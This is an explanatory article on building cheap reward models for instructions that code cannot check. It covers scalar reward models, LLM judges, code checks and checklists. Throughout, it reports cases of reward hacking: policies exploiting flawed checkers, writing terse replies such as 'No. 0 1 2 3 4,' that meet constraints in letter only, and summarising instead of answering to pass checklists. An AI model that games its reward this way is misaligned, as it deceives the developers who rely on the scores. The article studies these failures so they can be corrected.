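# Cheap and scalable reward models for instructions that code cannot check

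## What is an unverifiable instruction, and how is a model trained on it?

An unverifiable instruction is a request to a language model with at least one requirement that no fixed program can check. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers teach them to follow instructions partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses, each response gets a score, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can easily check whether a response has three bullet points, but a person or another model has to read the response to judge whether it is tactful, and training produces a great many responses. Lambert (2026) writes in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that reinforcement learning now uses more computing than pre-training, the first stage, in which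 a model learns from web text. The training of one recent model, Beam, used more than 100 million sampled attempts in four weeks.

### Hard and soft constraints

Suppose a shop tells its chatbot to write a customer apology that is under 100 words, mentions the refund and sounds warm. A few lines of code can count the words and search for "refund", with the same result every time. The length limit and the keyword are hard constraints, while warmth is a soft constraint because it depends on what the words mean to the reader.

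A program can't reliably check whether a response is warm by counting warm words. If it passed any response with at least four words from a list (sorry, truly, care, appreciate), it would pass "We are truly sorry that you did not appreciate our care instructions", which blames the reader. Extra rules for blame and sarcasm would catch that sentence, but there are too many ways to be cold in warm words for the rules to cover them all.

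Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) made the same distinction in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* when they built IFEval, a widely used test of instruction following. They listed 25 types of "verifiable instructions", such as word counts, required keywords and output in a given format. They gave "write with a funny tone" as an example of a request whose standard is unclear.

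Code can misjudge even hard constraints. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the sentence in bold has followed the instruction, but a simple text match fails because of the asterisks that mark the bold type. The refund in the apology is a worse problem, because a search for "refund" passes "we do not offer a refund" and fails "your money will be back in your account by Friday". So a hard constraint is often a checkable stand-in for something the user meant more loosely. From here on, the keyword counts as the requirement.

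### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here, the policy is the language model being trained, and its actions are the tokens it writes. The reward is the number that a response receives, and training adjusts the policy to raise it. The algorithm works the same way wherever the number comes from, so a carelessly designed reward will change the model as much as a carefully designed one.

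People could score a model's attempts, but they were too slow and expensive to score every one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead asked contractors to compare pairs of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and trained a second network to predict their choices. That network then supplied the reward, so people had to look at less than 1% of what the policy did.

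*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to written instructions. About 40 contractors wrote model answers and ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a reward model learned from the rankings. The contractors preferred the output of the resulting language model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

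The reward model in this scheme is a scalar reward model: it takes an instruction and a response and outputs one number, with no text. It learns through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. Write x for the instruction, y_w for the response that the labeller preferred, y_l for the one that lost, and r for the reward model's output. The formula gives the probability of the labeller's choice as

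$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training lowers the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the labelled pairs. If the model scores the winning apology one point above the losing one, it gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.73 and pays a loss of 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round by one point, the probability is 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

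This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 50 to every score doesn't change it, so a score of 2 for an apology is meaningful only when compared with another apology's score. The score also comes without reasons, so when an apology scores low, neither the policy nor the developer receives any information about whether the cause was a cold tone or a missing refund.

There is also no perfect answer for the model to learn. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and their reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside the training group about 70% of the time. Those figures are for overall preference, not warmth alone, but there is little reason to expect people to agree more about warmth.

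*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with AI feedback. It had a language model pick the less harmful of two responses according to a short list of written principles, and trained a preference model on those picks and on human labels for helpfulness. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI and human labels directly. On summarization, human raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels to a baseline trained on neither kind of label 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. The difference was not statistically significant. The paper estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

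Verifiable rewards replaced the learned reward model where the task allowed it. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a checking function gives a fixed reward for a correct response and nothing otherwise. About half of its roughly 30,000 training prompts had IFEval-type constraints, and the rest were mathematics problems.

A year later this had become the standard way to train reasoning, but it did not cover every task. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI used fixed rules to reward mathematics, code and logic. It avoided neural reward models for those tasks because the policy learned to exploit them in large runs. General requests had no such rule, so the company used reward models for them, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. The apology is one of these general requests, because a rule can check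 its length and keyword but the reward for its tone has to come from another source.

### Code, judges and reward models

Developers who want a score for the apology can now choose from four sources.

Code handles the word count and the keyword, at almost no charge per response, and is silent on tone.

An LLM judge is a language model that reads the response and grades it. It might answer yes or no to "does this sound warm?", give a score out of ten, or work through a checklist. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) score the checklist as a weighted average of yes-or-no criteria, and note that a verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check. The judge needs no training of its own, but a large model has to run for every response.

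A distilled judge is a smaller model trained to reproduce the verdicts, and sometimes the reasoning, of a larger model, called its teacher. The teacher is used only to build the training data, and the smaller model does the grading afterwards. It is not yet settled how small the judge can be, but *TinyJudge* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses judges as small as 0.6 billion parameters.

The scalar reward model is the older option, and it overlaps with the distilled judge. Lee and colleagues remark that training a reward model on AI labels is itself a form of distillation. For example, DeepSeek-AI's helpfulness model outputs only a number, but it learned from 66,000 pairs judged by DeepSeek-V3, one of the company's own language models. The practical difference is that a distilled judge usually answers a stated question, such as whether the tone is warm, while a scalar reward model scores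 the response as a whole.

Early evidence suggests that a reward model trained on an LLM's verdicts is a worse source of reward than the LLM itself. Lee and colleagues also tried using the LLM's mark, from 1 to 10, as the reward during training. With labelling models of the same size, human raters preferred the policy trained on direct marks over the policy trained through a reward model 60% of the time. One likely cause is staleness, because the reward model learned from responses the policy wrote before training, and the policy's writing drifts away from them as training goes on. An LLM judge that wasn't trained on such responses is less prone to this problem, though the policy can still start producing writing that the judge grades inaccurately.

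Sources can also be combined. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checks hard constraints with code and soft ones with an LLM, scores each group 0 or 1, and averages the two scores.

### From scores to learning

Most of the experiments on instruction following use the algorithm GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of G responses to one instruction, each gets a reward r_i, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

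$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where r̄ is the average of the group's G rewards and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread.

A positive advantage makes every token of that response more likely, and a negative one makes them all less likely. PPO, the algorithm Ouyang and colleagues used, needs another network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the estimate, which saves the memory that network would take up. But it needs many responses to each instruction (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*), and each response has to be scored.

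Suppose the policy writes four apologies. Response A is short, mentions the refund and is warm. B is short and mentions the refund, but it is cold. C is warm, but it is 140 words long and omits the refund. D is cold, 140 words long and also omits the refund. The code and the judge each contribute half of the score.

| Response | Hard constraints met | Warm | Score | Advantage | Score if the judge passes D's tone | Advantage then |
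|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 1 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | yes | no | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| C | no | yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| D | no | no | 0 | −1.41 | 0.5 | −0.58 |

With correct scores, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.354. Training makes the policy more likely to produce A and less likely to produce D, and doesn't directly reinforce or discourage B or C.

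A false positive is a verdict that a response meets a criterion when it does not. If the judge makes one such mistake, by passing the tone of D, the mean rises to 0.625, the standard deviation falls to about 0.217, and all four advantages change, including those of the three responses that the judge graded correctly. Training now pushes B and C, which were each half right, down as hard as D, which got everything wrong.

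The lost lesson is easiest to see in C and D, which fail the hard constraints in the same way and differ only in warmth. With correct scores, C was 1.41 above D, so the policy could learn that a warm response beats a cold one even when both are too long. After the mistake they are level, and the policy can learn warmth only from the gap between A and B. B and D are now level too, so the policy no longer learns that a cold apology should at least be short and mention the refund. If the judge had passed the tone of all four, warmth would have made no difference to the reward.

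A mistake in one group does little harm, because a run contains many thousands of groups and scattered errors partly cancel. Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel, and the policy can learn to exploit them. For example, if the judge passes every response that opens with "We're so sorry", the policy will sooner or later write that opening, be rewarded for it, and write it more often.

### Reward hacking

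Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) traces this concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. Christiano and colleagues gave it as a reason to learn rewards from people, since a simple hand-written reward for scrambling an egg will often produce behaviour that scores well without doing what people wanted. But a learned reward is also an approximation, so a policy can exploit its errors too.

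Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this carefully for learned rewards. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of humans to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking how the gold model scored the policies' responses.

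The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. A little calculus puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Beyond it, more training makes the policy worse. This is over-optimization, a stricter notion than reward hacking in general, since the true quality has to fall and not merely stand still.

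In these experiments, larger reward models generally led to higher gold scores, and so did more training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. The effect of size suggests that a very small model might grade warmth poorly. But these were models of overall preference, built on GPT-3, and a model that only has to answer one narrow question may not need to be as large. Whether the result carries over has to be tested, and much of the later disagreement about small judges depends on the answer.

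Models can also exploit rewards computed by code. "Sorry. Refund." satisfies both hard constraints of the apology but is a poor apology. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found publicly released models that met more constraints but wrote worse responses after training on verifiable rewards. The code checked the constraints correctly, but the constraints didn't cover everything that makes a response good.

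### Cost and robustness

Two yardsticks serve to compare the sources of reward. Cost has a part that the developer pays once and a part that grows with the length of training:

$$\text{total cost} = F + cN$$

Judging N responses costs F + cN, where F is the cost of labelling data and training the judge, and c is the cost of judging one response. An off-the-shelf LLM judge has an F close to zero but a large c. A distilled judge has a large F and a small c, so it costs less in total once N exceeds F divided by the saving per response.

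*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-V3 read each of the 66,000 pairs for the helpfulness model four times, or at least 264,000 readings before that model's training began. DeepSeek's main run on rule-based rewards had 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question, or about 5.3 million responses to score. An LLM judge scoring a run of that length would need about twenty times as many readings as DeepSeek-V3 made. Time is also part of c, because expensive processors may sit idle until the scores arrive.

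Robustness is whether the gains from training remain when a different grader evaluates the responses. To test it, human readers or a reference judge compare the policy's responses from before and after training. A reference judge is a stronger judge, or a panel of stronger judges, that was not used in training. A rise in the training judge's own scores is not evidence of robustness, because a policy that had only learned to exploit that judge's flaws would show the same rise.

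Both kinds of outside grader have weaknesses. A reference judge may make the same mistakes as the training judge, especially if the two come from the same family of models, and then it will wrongly accept the tone of response D for the same reason. Human readers have biases too. Lee and colleagues noticed that their trained policies wrote longer responses than the baseline, which might have swayed the raters. The gains remained after they corrected for length.

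## How far can rewards written as code go?

Code can grade only what someone can state as a rule. For a length limit the rule fits on one line, and Peng and colleagues give this example for a limit of 800 words:

```python
def check_following(response):
    return len(response.split()) <= 800
```

The program splits the response at every space and line break, counts the pieces, and returns True or False. Another example checks that the word "huge" appears three times, but it also counts those four letters inside longer words such as "hugely".

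### Writing and testing a check

People wrote the checks for the best-known tests. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built IFBench because models had overfitted to the 25 templates of IFEval, where even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. They asked users of language models which constraints they had tried, wrote more themselves, and kept those they could pair with a Python function. This left 58 new constraints, ranging from using at least N pronouns to starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Annotators then checked that each constraint suited its prompt, since a constraint about programming makes no sense in a request for a summary.

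Writing checking functions by hand is too slow for thousands of differently worded requirements. For VERIF, which combines code with an LLM judge, Peng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, write the function for each hard constraint. They checked the functions by hand and found almost no errors, which they thought was because the functions were simple.

A developer also has to decide how to combine several verdicts into one reward. Yoon and colleagues use the share of constraints met, so a response that meets four out of five earns 0.8. VERIF gives the same response 0 for its hard constraints, because a response has to meet all of them.

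Two audits compared such programs with human readers. *CAPITU* (2026), a test in Brazilian Portuguese, had people review 100 verdicts. They agreed with 92, including all 53 passes. In the other eight, the program had failed a response that they would have passed. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) compared 19 checkers with labels that people had written without seeing the verdicts. Eighteen matched exactly, but one of these first had to be fixed because it mistook the opening line of a code block for a short title. The remaining checker wrongly failed three of 15 responses. The samples are small, but both suggest that a carefully written check rarely passes a response that breaks the constraint as written.

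### VERIF: code for hard constraints, a judge for the rest

Peng and colleagues needed instructions with many constraints that a single response could meet, so they started from about 25,000 existing pairs of instruction and response. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, listed constraints that each response already satisfied, such as its style. Scripts added length limits based on the response's real length, because language models are bad at judging length. They then dropped instructions with fewer than two constraints, which left the VerInstruct dataset of 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each.

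During training, code checks length, keywords and simple formats. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, judges in one pass whether the response meets all the other constraints. The reward is the average of the two verdicts, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

Before training anything, they tested this division of labour on pairs of responses in which one broke a constraint. (This test is also called IFBench, but is unrelated to the one above.) The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method picked the better response.

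| Method | Hard constraint broken | Soft constraint broken | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct only | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the scores below that probably come from ties, where a checker gives both responses the same verdict and so fails to pick the better one. If so, code found no difference in most of the soft pairs, and QwQ missed or misjudged about half of them. The combination is clearly the best of the four but still a weak grader. QwQ did especially badly on keywords and length, which code can check with very little compute.

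The training results were much better than these scores would suggest. The main run started from Tulu 3 SFT, the version of Tulu 3 trained only on example answers, and used GRPO with 16 responses per instruction. The model's score on IFEval rose from 68.4% to 84.5%. The finished Tulu 3, which was trained on about 271,000 preference pairs and had its own training on verifiable rewards, scored 79.7%. The score of a second policy, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, rose from 59.9% to 75.6%. The gains extended to things VerInstruct doesn't contain, such as instructions spread over three turns of conversation. The best versions usually appeared within 200 steps, after training on less than a third of the data.

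The IFEval figures are probably a little high, because Peng and colleagues also used IFEval to choose which saved version of the model to keep. Multi-IF and CFBench, the other two tests they used when they removed parts of the reward and retrained the model, don't have this problem. Multi-IF covers conversations in several languages, and CFBench grades responses against checklists that include soft constraints.

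| Reward used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tulu 3 SFT) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard, QwQ for soft (VERIF) | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

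The code-only reward did worst on all three tests and lowered the model's CFBench score by four points. The comparison is uneven because about 78% of the constraints in VerInstruct are soft, and the code-only reward ignored them. But using only the judge for soft constraints raised the IFEval score by more than using only code did, even though IFEval contains only hard constraints. Part of the reason may be that some format constraints, such as nested structures, were too hard to check in Python and went to the judge.

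Removing the code checks lowers scores surprisingly little if the judge does them instead. When QwQ graded everything, scores were within three points of VERIF's on each test. Replacing QwQ with a larger model that doesn't reason first caused a larger drop on IFEval and Multi-IF. So in this experiment the choice of judge mattered at least as much as the use of code. Peng and colleagues also distilled QwQ's verdicts into a 7-billion-parameter verifier so that judging would take less compute. *TinyJudge* later compared hard-only and soft-only training.

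### Training on checkable constraints alone

If constraint-following were a single skill, a model could learn it from constraints that code can check and apply it to those that code cannot. Pyatkin and colleagues tested part of this idea by measuring whether training on some checkable constraints helps a model follow other checkable ones. They wrote 29 training constraints, separate from the 58 in IFBench, combined them with those from IFEval, and attached up to six at a time to ordinary requests.

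The main policy was an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had already been trained on preference pairs. Training raised its score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval, which uses the templates it was trained on, and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, which uses new ones. The skill transferred, but the model still failed more than half of the new constraints. The improvement was also uneven. Scores rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on constraints about word choice, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting.

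Training with several constraints per request worked better than training with one, even though the prompts in IFBench have at most two. The numbers in the constraints also mattered. A policy trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one whose training included the tested range. The policy seems to have learned a set of related behaviours more than a general concept of a limit.

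The quality of the policy's answers fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares whole responses with those of a reference model. Its scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points, so it had kept most of its earlier abilities, but it had learned to put the constraints ahead of the request. In one example, it had to work out what price would bring a flower shop the most profit, and to answer in at least 972 words with several keywords and six highlighted passages. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold and never mentioned flowers.

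In VERIF, training with code and a judge raised Tulu 3 SFT's AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0. But the two models finished with similar scores, 22.0 and 21.3. One score rose and the other fell, perhaps mostly because the models started from different points, and a model that has never learned from preferences has far more room to improve. The comparison is therefore only suggestive evidence for adding a judge.

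### Checks that are too strict or too lenient

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards, most of them on mathematics and code. They write ρ⁺ for the share of wrong responses that a checker passes and ρ⁻ for the share of correct responses that it fails. If the errors are random, the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong response shrinks from 1 to

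$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

Learning slows down as J falls, stops when J is 0, and goes backwards when J is negative. Rule-based math checkers accept almost no wrong answers but reject between 7% and 14% of correct ones on average, often because of notation such as "0.5" for "1/2". That puts J at about 0.9.

Real errors, however, follow patterns. A strict check rejects the same kind of response every time, so the policy learns to avoid it. In one experiment in the survey, the checker rejected answers in English and the policy switched to Chinese. In another, a model trained with an ordinary strict checker ended at 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when the researchers corrected the wrongful rejections. If an instruction checker fails an email for using bold type, the policy will learn to stop using it, which is a small loss.

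Lenient checks can do much more damage, but they don't always. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write programs and rewarded it for passing about three public tests per task. A second copy had to pass about 105 different tests per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. Close to half of the programs that passed the weak tests but failed the stricter ones were truly broken, and the stricter tests were wrong about some of the others. Yet the two models finished within 0.2 points of each other on new tasks, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow over the 400 training steps.

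Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a deliberately flawed checker, which accepted wrong arithmetic answers if they contained the word "python". The policy ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. The weak tests in Zhang's experiment were harder to exploit, because each let through particular mistakes on a particular task and the model had no general way to produce them. With the flawed arithmetic checker, the policy only had to write "python" to collect undeserved reward. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the checker's error rate matters less than whether the policy can find and repeat what triggers the errors.

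This is bad news even for accurate instruction checks, because a required keyword is exactly this kind of trigger.

### Constraints met in letter only

In 2026, Yoon and colleagues measured the loss in answer quality on five setups, with models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 95,000 prompts with checkable constraints, then scored it on IFBench in two ways. Code measured the share of prompts whose constraints the model met, and a strong LLM judge rated from 1 to 10 how well it answered the request itself. On average, constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0, with a drop in every setup.

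Some loss of quality is inevitable, because a constraint such as "use no word twice" makes any recipe worse. But quality also fell by 1.3 points on prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training, so the constraints can't be the whole explanation.

Something similar happens with large commercial models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked a question and told to include exactly five numbers in its answer, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The code gave this reply full marks, but the judges gave it 2 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for the model's answer to the same question without the requirement.

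*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tracked this process while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues had published. By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum and the median response had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words. The model gained 16 points on IFBench but lost 1.8 on AdvancedIF, a test with criteria written by experts.

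Several methods make the reward depend on the request again. Pyatkin and colleagues added a scalar reward model. A response that met constraints got an extra point if the reward model scored it above 7, roughly the average, and lost half a point otherwise. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) has an LLM identify the instruction's purpose and judge whether the response achieves it. A response that fails this check gets no reward, even if it passes every script and every soft criterion.

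Yoon and colleagues found a way to do it without any judge. Their method, CALIF, uses the probability that the untrained policy would assign to the response if it saw only the request, without the constraints. "No. 0 1 2 3 4," is a very unlikely reply to an ordinary question. Let ℓ be the average log-probability per token of the response, and v the share of constraints that it meets. Before training, the policy writes one answer with the constraints and one without, and their log-probabilities set a lower bound ℓ₀ and an upper bound ℓ₁. The reward is then

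$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \text{ or } v = 0 \end{cases}$$

The upper bound is there because the policy can exploit probability too. When the reward simply favored likely text, a 1.7-billion-parameter model began to repeat itself, its responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality score fell to 1.9.

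Both repairs worked, at a price:

| Experiment | Reward | Constraints met on IFBench | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyatkin and colleagues | before training | 25.5% | 33.5 (AlpacaEval 2) |
| | code | 44.6% | 21.3 |
| | code and reward model | 30% | 31.6 |
| Yoon and colleagues | before training | 27.0% | 4.5 (out of 10) |
| | code | 44.9% | 3.0 |
| | code and CALIF | 34.6% | 4.6 |

The reward model kept about a quarter of the gain in constraint scores, and CALIF kept a little over two fifths. So a large part of the apparent gain from code-only training probably comes from responses that meet the constraints without fulfilling the request. A developer who looked only at the constraint score would choose the worst model in each experiment.

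Goldstein and colleagues went further and changed the training data. Their tasks ask for a document with an outline, and an LLM judge checks whether each section contains the required content. The responses stayed at a reasonable length, but scores outside their own test rose by only 0.8 points on IFBench and 0.9 on AdvancedIF. Judging content seems to prevent the damage but teach little that transfers to other tests.

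### Programs in place of a judge

All of these checks test narrow properties. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) ask whether code can also grade overall quality. Their system, PAJAMA, has a language model write judging programs once, then runs those programs instead of the model. It works in five steps.

1. Claude Opus 4.6 receives one of ten rubrics, such as readability or relevance, and ten example pairs with the better response marked. It writes a Python function that takes a request and a response and returns a score. The researchers collect 80 such programs and filter out near-copies.
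2. Each program scores both responses in a pair, and the system rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. The program votes for the response with the higher score, or abstains if the gap is below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.05, scores of 0.70 and 0.40 produce a vote and scores of 0.70 and 0.68 do not.
4. On up to 500 labelled pairs, the system discards programs that do worse than chance and keeps the best. Between 8 and 21 survive, depending on the dataset.
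5. A statistical model estimates how reliable each program is from how often it agrees with the others, and weights the votes accordingly. If the result is close to even, the pair can go to an LLM judge.

Without the rubrics, Claude wrote programs that mostly repeated each other, and accuracy on one dataset fell from 81% to 67%.

Across five datasets of response pairs, the programs picked the preferred response 78.1% of the time, at 439 pairs per second on an ordinary processor. OLMo-2-13B-Instruct, an open model with 13 billion parameters, scored 79.7% and was 47 times slower. OLMo is not a strong judge by current standards, though, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is similar in size, scored 87.8%. The programs did best on datasets where GPT-4 had labelled the preferred responses, and scored only 70% and 72% on the two labelled by people.

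Huang and colleagues then used the votes to train a scalar reward model. They took 20,000 pairs from each of two GPT-4-labeled datasets, Prometheus and JudgeLM, and had the programs relabel the pairs. Then they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each set of labels with the Bradley-Terry loss. RewardBench, a public test of reward models, measures how often a model gives the better of two responses a higher score.

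| Training pairs | Labels from | Labelling cost | Accuracy on the same dataset | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.2% | 52.2 |
| Prometheus | programs | $7.21 | 92.2% | 55.8 |
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.2% | 57.5 |
| JudgeLM | programs | $6.49 | 82.8% | 61.6 |

The programs' labels gave better results on RewardBench, by 3.60 and 4.05 points, for about a fiftieth of the cost. The cost is also fixed, since labelling a million pairs would need no further calls to Claude. In the cost formula, F is about seven dollars and c is close to zero.

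Guessing would score about 50 on RewardBench, so all four reward models are poor, and the gains over GPT-4's labels make them only slightly less so. The results also vary by category. With the Prometheus pairs, the programs' labels lowered the score on the hard chat questions from 38.8 to 30.0. Many of those questions pair a good answer with a worse one designed to look attractive, and a score far below 50 means that the reward model usually preferred the worse answer.

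### Which soft qualities code can approximate

According to the rubrics, the programs measure readability by sentence length, syllable counts and variety of vocabulary, and relevance by the overlap between the words of the request and those of the response. They treat headings and lists as signs of organization, words such as "likely" as signs of proper caution, and names, dates and numbers as signs of evidence. Such stand-ins are reasonable for qualities that can be seen in the surface of the text, as readability, conciseness and layout mostly can.

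Code cannot check factual accuracy. A program can detect that a response contains a citation, but not whether the cited source exists or supports the claim. When Huang and colleagues added fake references to one of two equally good responses, the programs' verdicts changed in 20% of cases. Decorative formatting changed them in 23%, more often than for any of the nine LLM judges tested. The programs had a clear advantage in consistency, since the order of the two responses never changed their verdicts but changed those of every LLM judge at least 40% of the time.

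People can also read and repair a program, which they can't do with a language model. The researchers had a coding agent remove the bonuses for bullet points and similar features, and the share of verdicts that changed with formatting fell from 23% to 14%. But the response with added formatting then won slightly more often overall, 53% of the time instead of 49%.

None of the ten rubrics covers tone. A program that counted warm words would pass a cold apology that used them. Sending doubtful cases to an LLM judge might not catch this error, because the system treats a case as doubtful only when the programs abstain or disagree, and programs that all count the same words will agree.

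Huang and colleagues did not train a policy against the programs, so nobody knows how well the programs would work as a reward. The flower-shop answer is a reason to expect problems. Headings, dates and the word "likely" are as easy to produce as a keyword in bold, and a policy rewarded for them will probably learn to add them.

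## How does a large language model grade what code cannot?

An LLM judge is more likely than a word count to detect that an apology is cold, because it applies what it learned about language to the whole sentence. Most judges are ordinary language models given a grading prompt, which contains the instruction, the response, a question about the response and a format for the answer. Some prompts add a checklist of criteria or a reference answer for comparison.

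### What the judge returns

The simplest verdict is yes or no, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. This reward can't distinguish a barely warm apology from a very warm one, so the policy learns nothing from a group in which every apology passes.

A numeric grade can make finer distinctions. In their simplest prompt, Gunjal and colleagues ask the model for a whole number from 1 ("very poor") to 10 ("excellent"), in a fixed format that a program can read. They then convert the number to a 0-to-1 scale.

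An expected score is finer still. Before a language model writes a number, it computes a probability for each token it could write next. If p(k) is the probability of the score k, the expected score is

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k)$$

Suppose the judge gives one apology a 7 with probability 0.5, an 8 with probability 0.3 and a 4 with probability 0.2. The expected score is 6.7. For a second apology, the probabilities of 7 and 8 are the same, but the remaining 0.2 is on 9 instead of 4, so the expected score is 7.7. The most likely score is 7 for both, so a developer who used only that score would treat the two apologies as equal.

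Computing the expected score this way takes one run of the judge, but the developer needs access to the probabilities. It also works less well for a judge that reasons first, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning it wrote in that run. The developer can instead ask the same question many times and average the answers, which approaches the same value but takes much more compute.

### One grade or a checklist

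A judge that gives one overall grade also has to decide what matters, and it can do this badly. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded two Spanish translations of "Hello how are you doing?". The model gave an overall mark of 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of Spanish and fragments of other languages. When it graded them on a two-item checklist (whether the text was in Spanish, and whether it was an accurate and complete translation), the correct translation got 95.2 and the jumble got 0.

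They chose this example to support their argument, but they also tested the idea on a large scale. Their method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), gives each instruction its own checklist of yes-or-no questions, and a response is acceptable only if every answer is yes.

A language model can extract a checklist from the instruction, but the checklist tends to repeat the instruction in pieces. For the shop's apology, one item would be whether the text is warm, which was already hard for the judge to grade.

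RLCF instead builds its checklist from possible failures. Four small Qwen models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, respond to the instruction with varying success. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads their responses, lists the ways a response could fail, and weights each from 0 to 100 by importance. If a small model had written "We are truly sorry that you did not appreciate our care instructions", the checklist might include "Does the apology avoid blaming the customer?", which is much easier to answer than a question about warmth.

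Viswanathan and colleagues compared the two kinds of checklist by hand on 50 instructions and preferred the ones based on failures 56% of the time and the extracted ones 38%. The largest difference was in how often items tested only one thing (90% against 68%). They wanted narrow, objective items to reduce false positives.

Some early policies learned to exploit the checklists by writing a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself, presumably because an overview can touch on every item. The researchers therefore added one universal criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It requires the response to address the request directly, without off-topic material, and to suit the context, "whether it requires professionalism, friendliness, formality, or neutrality". This breaks their rule that an item should test one thing. It also puts tone on every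 checklist, but only as half of a very broad criterion.

### From checklist to training

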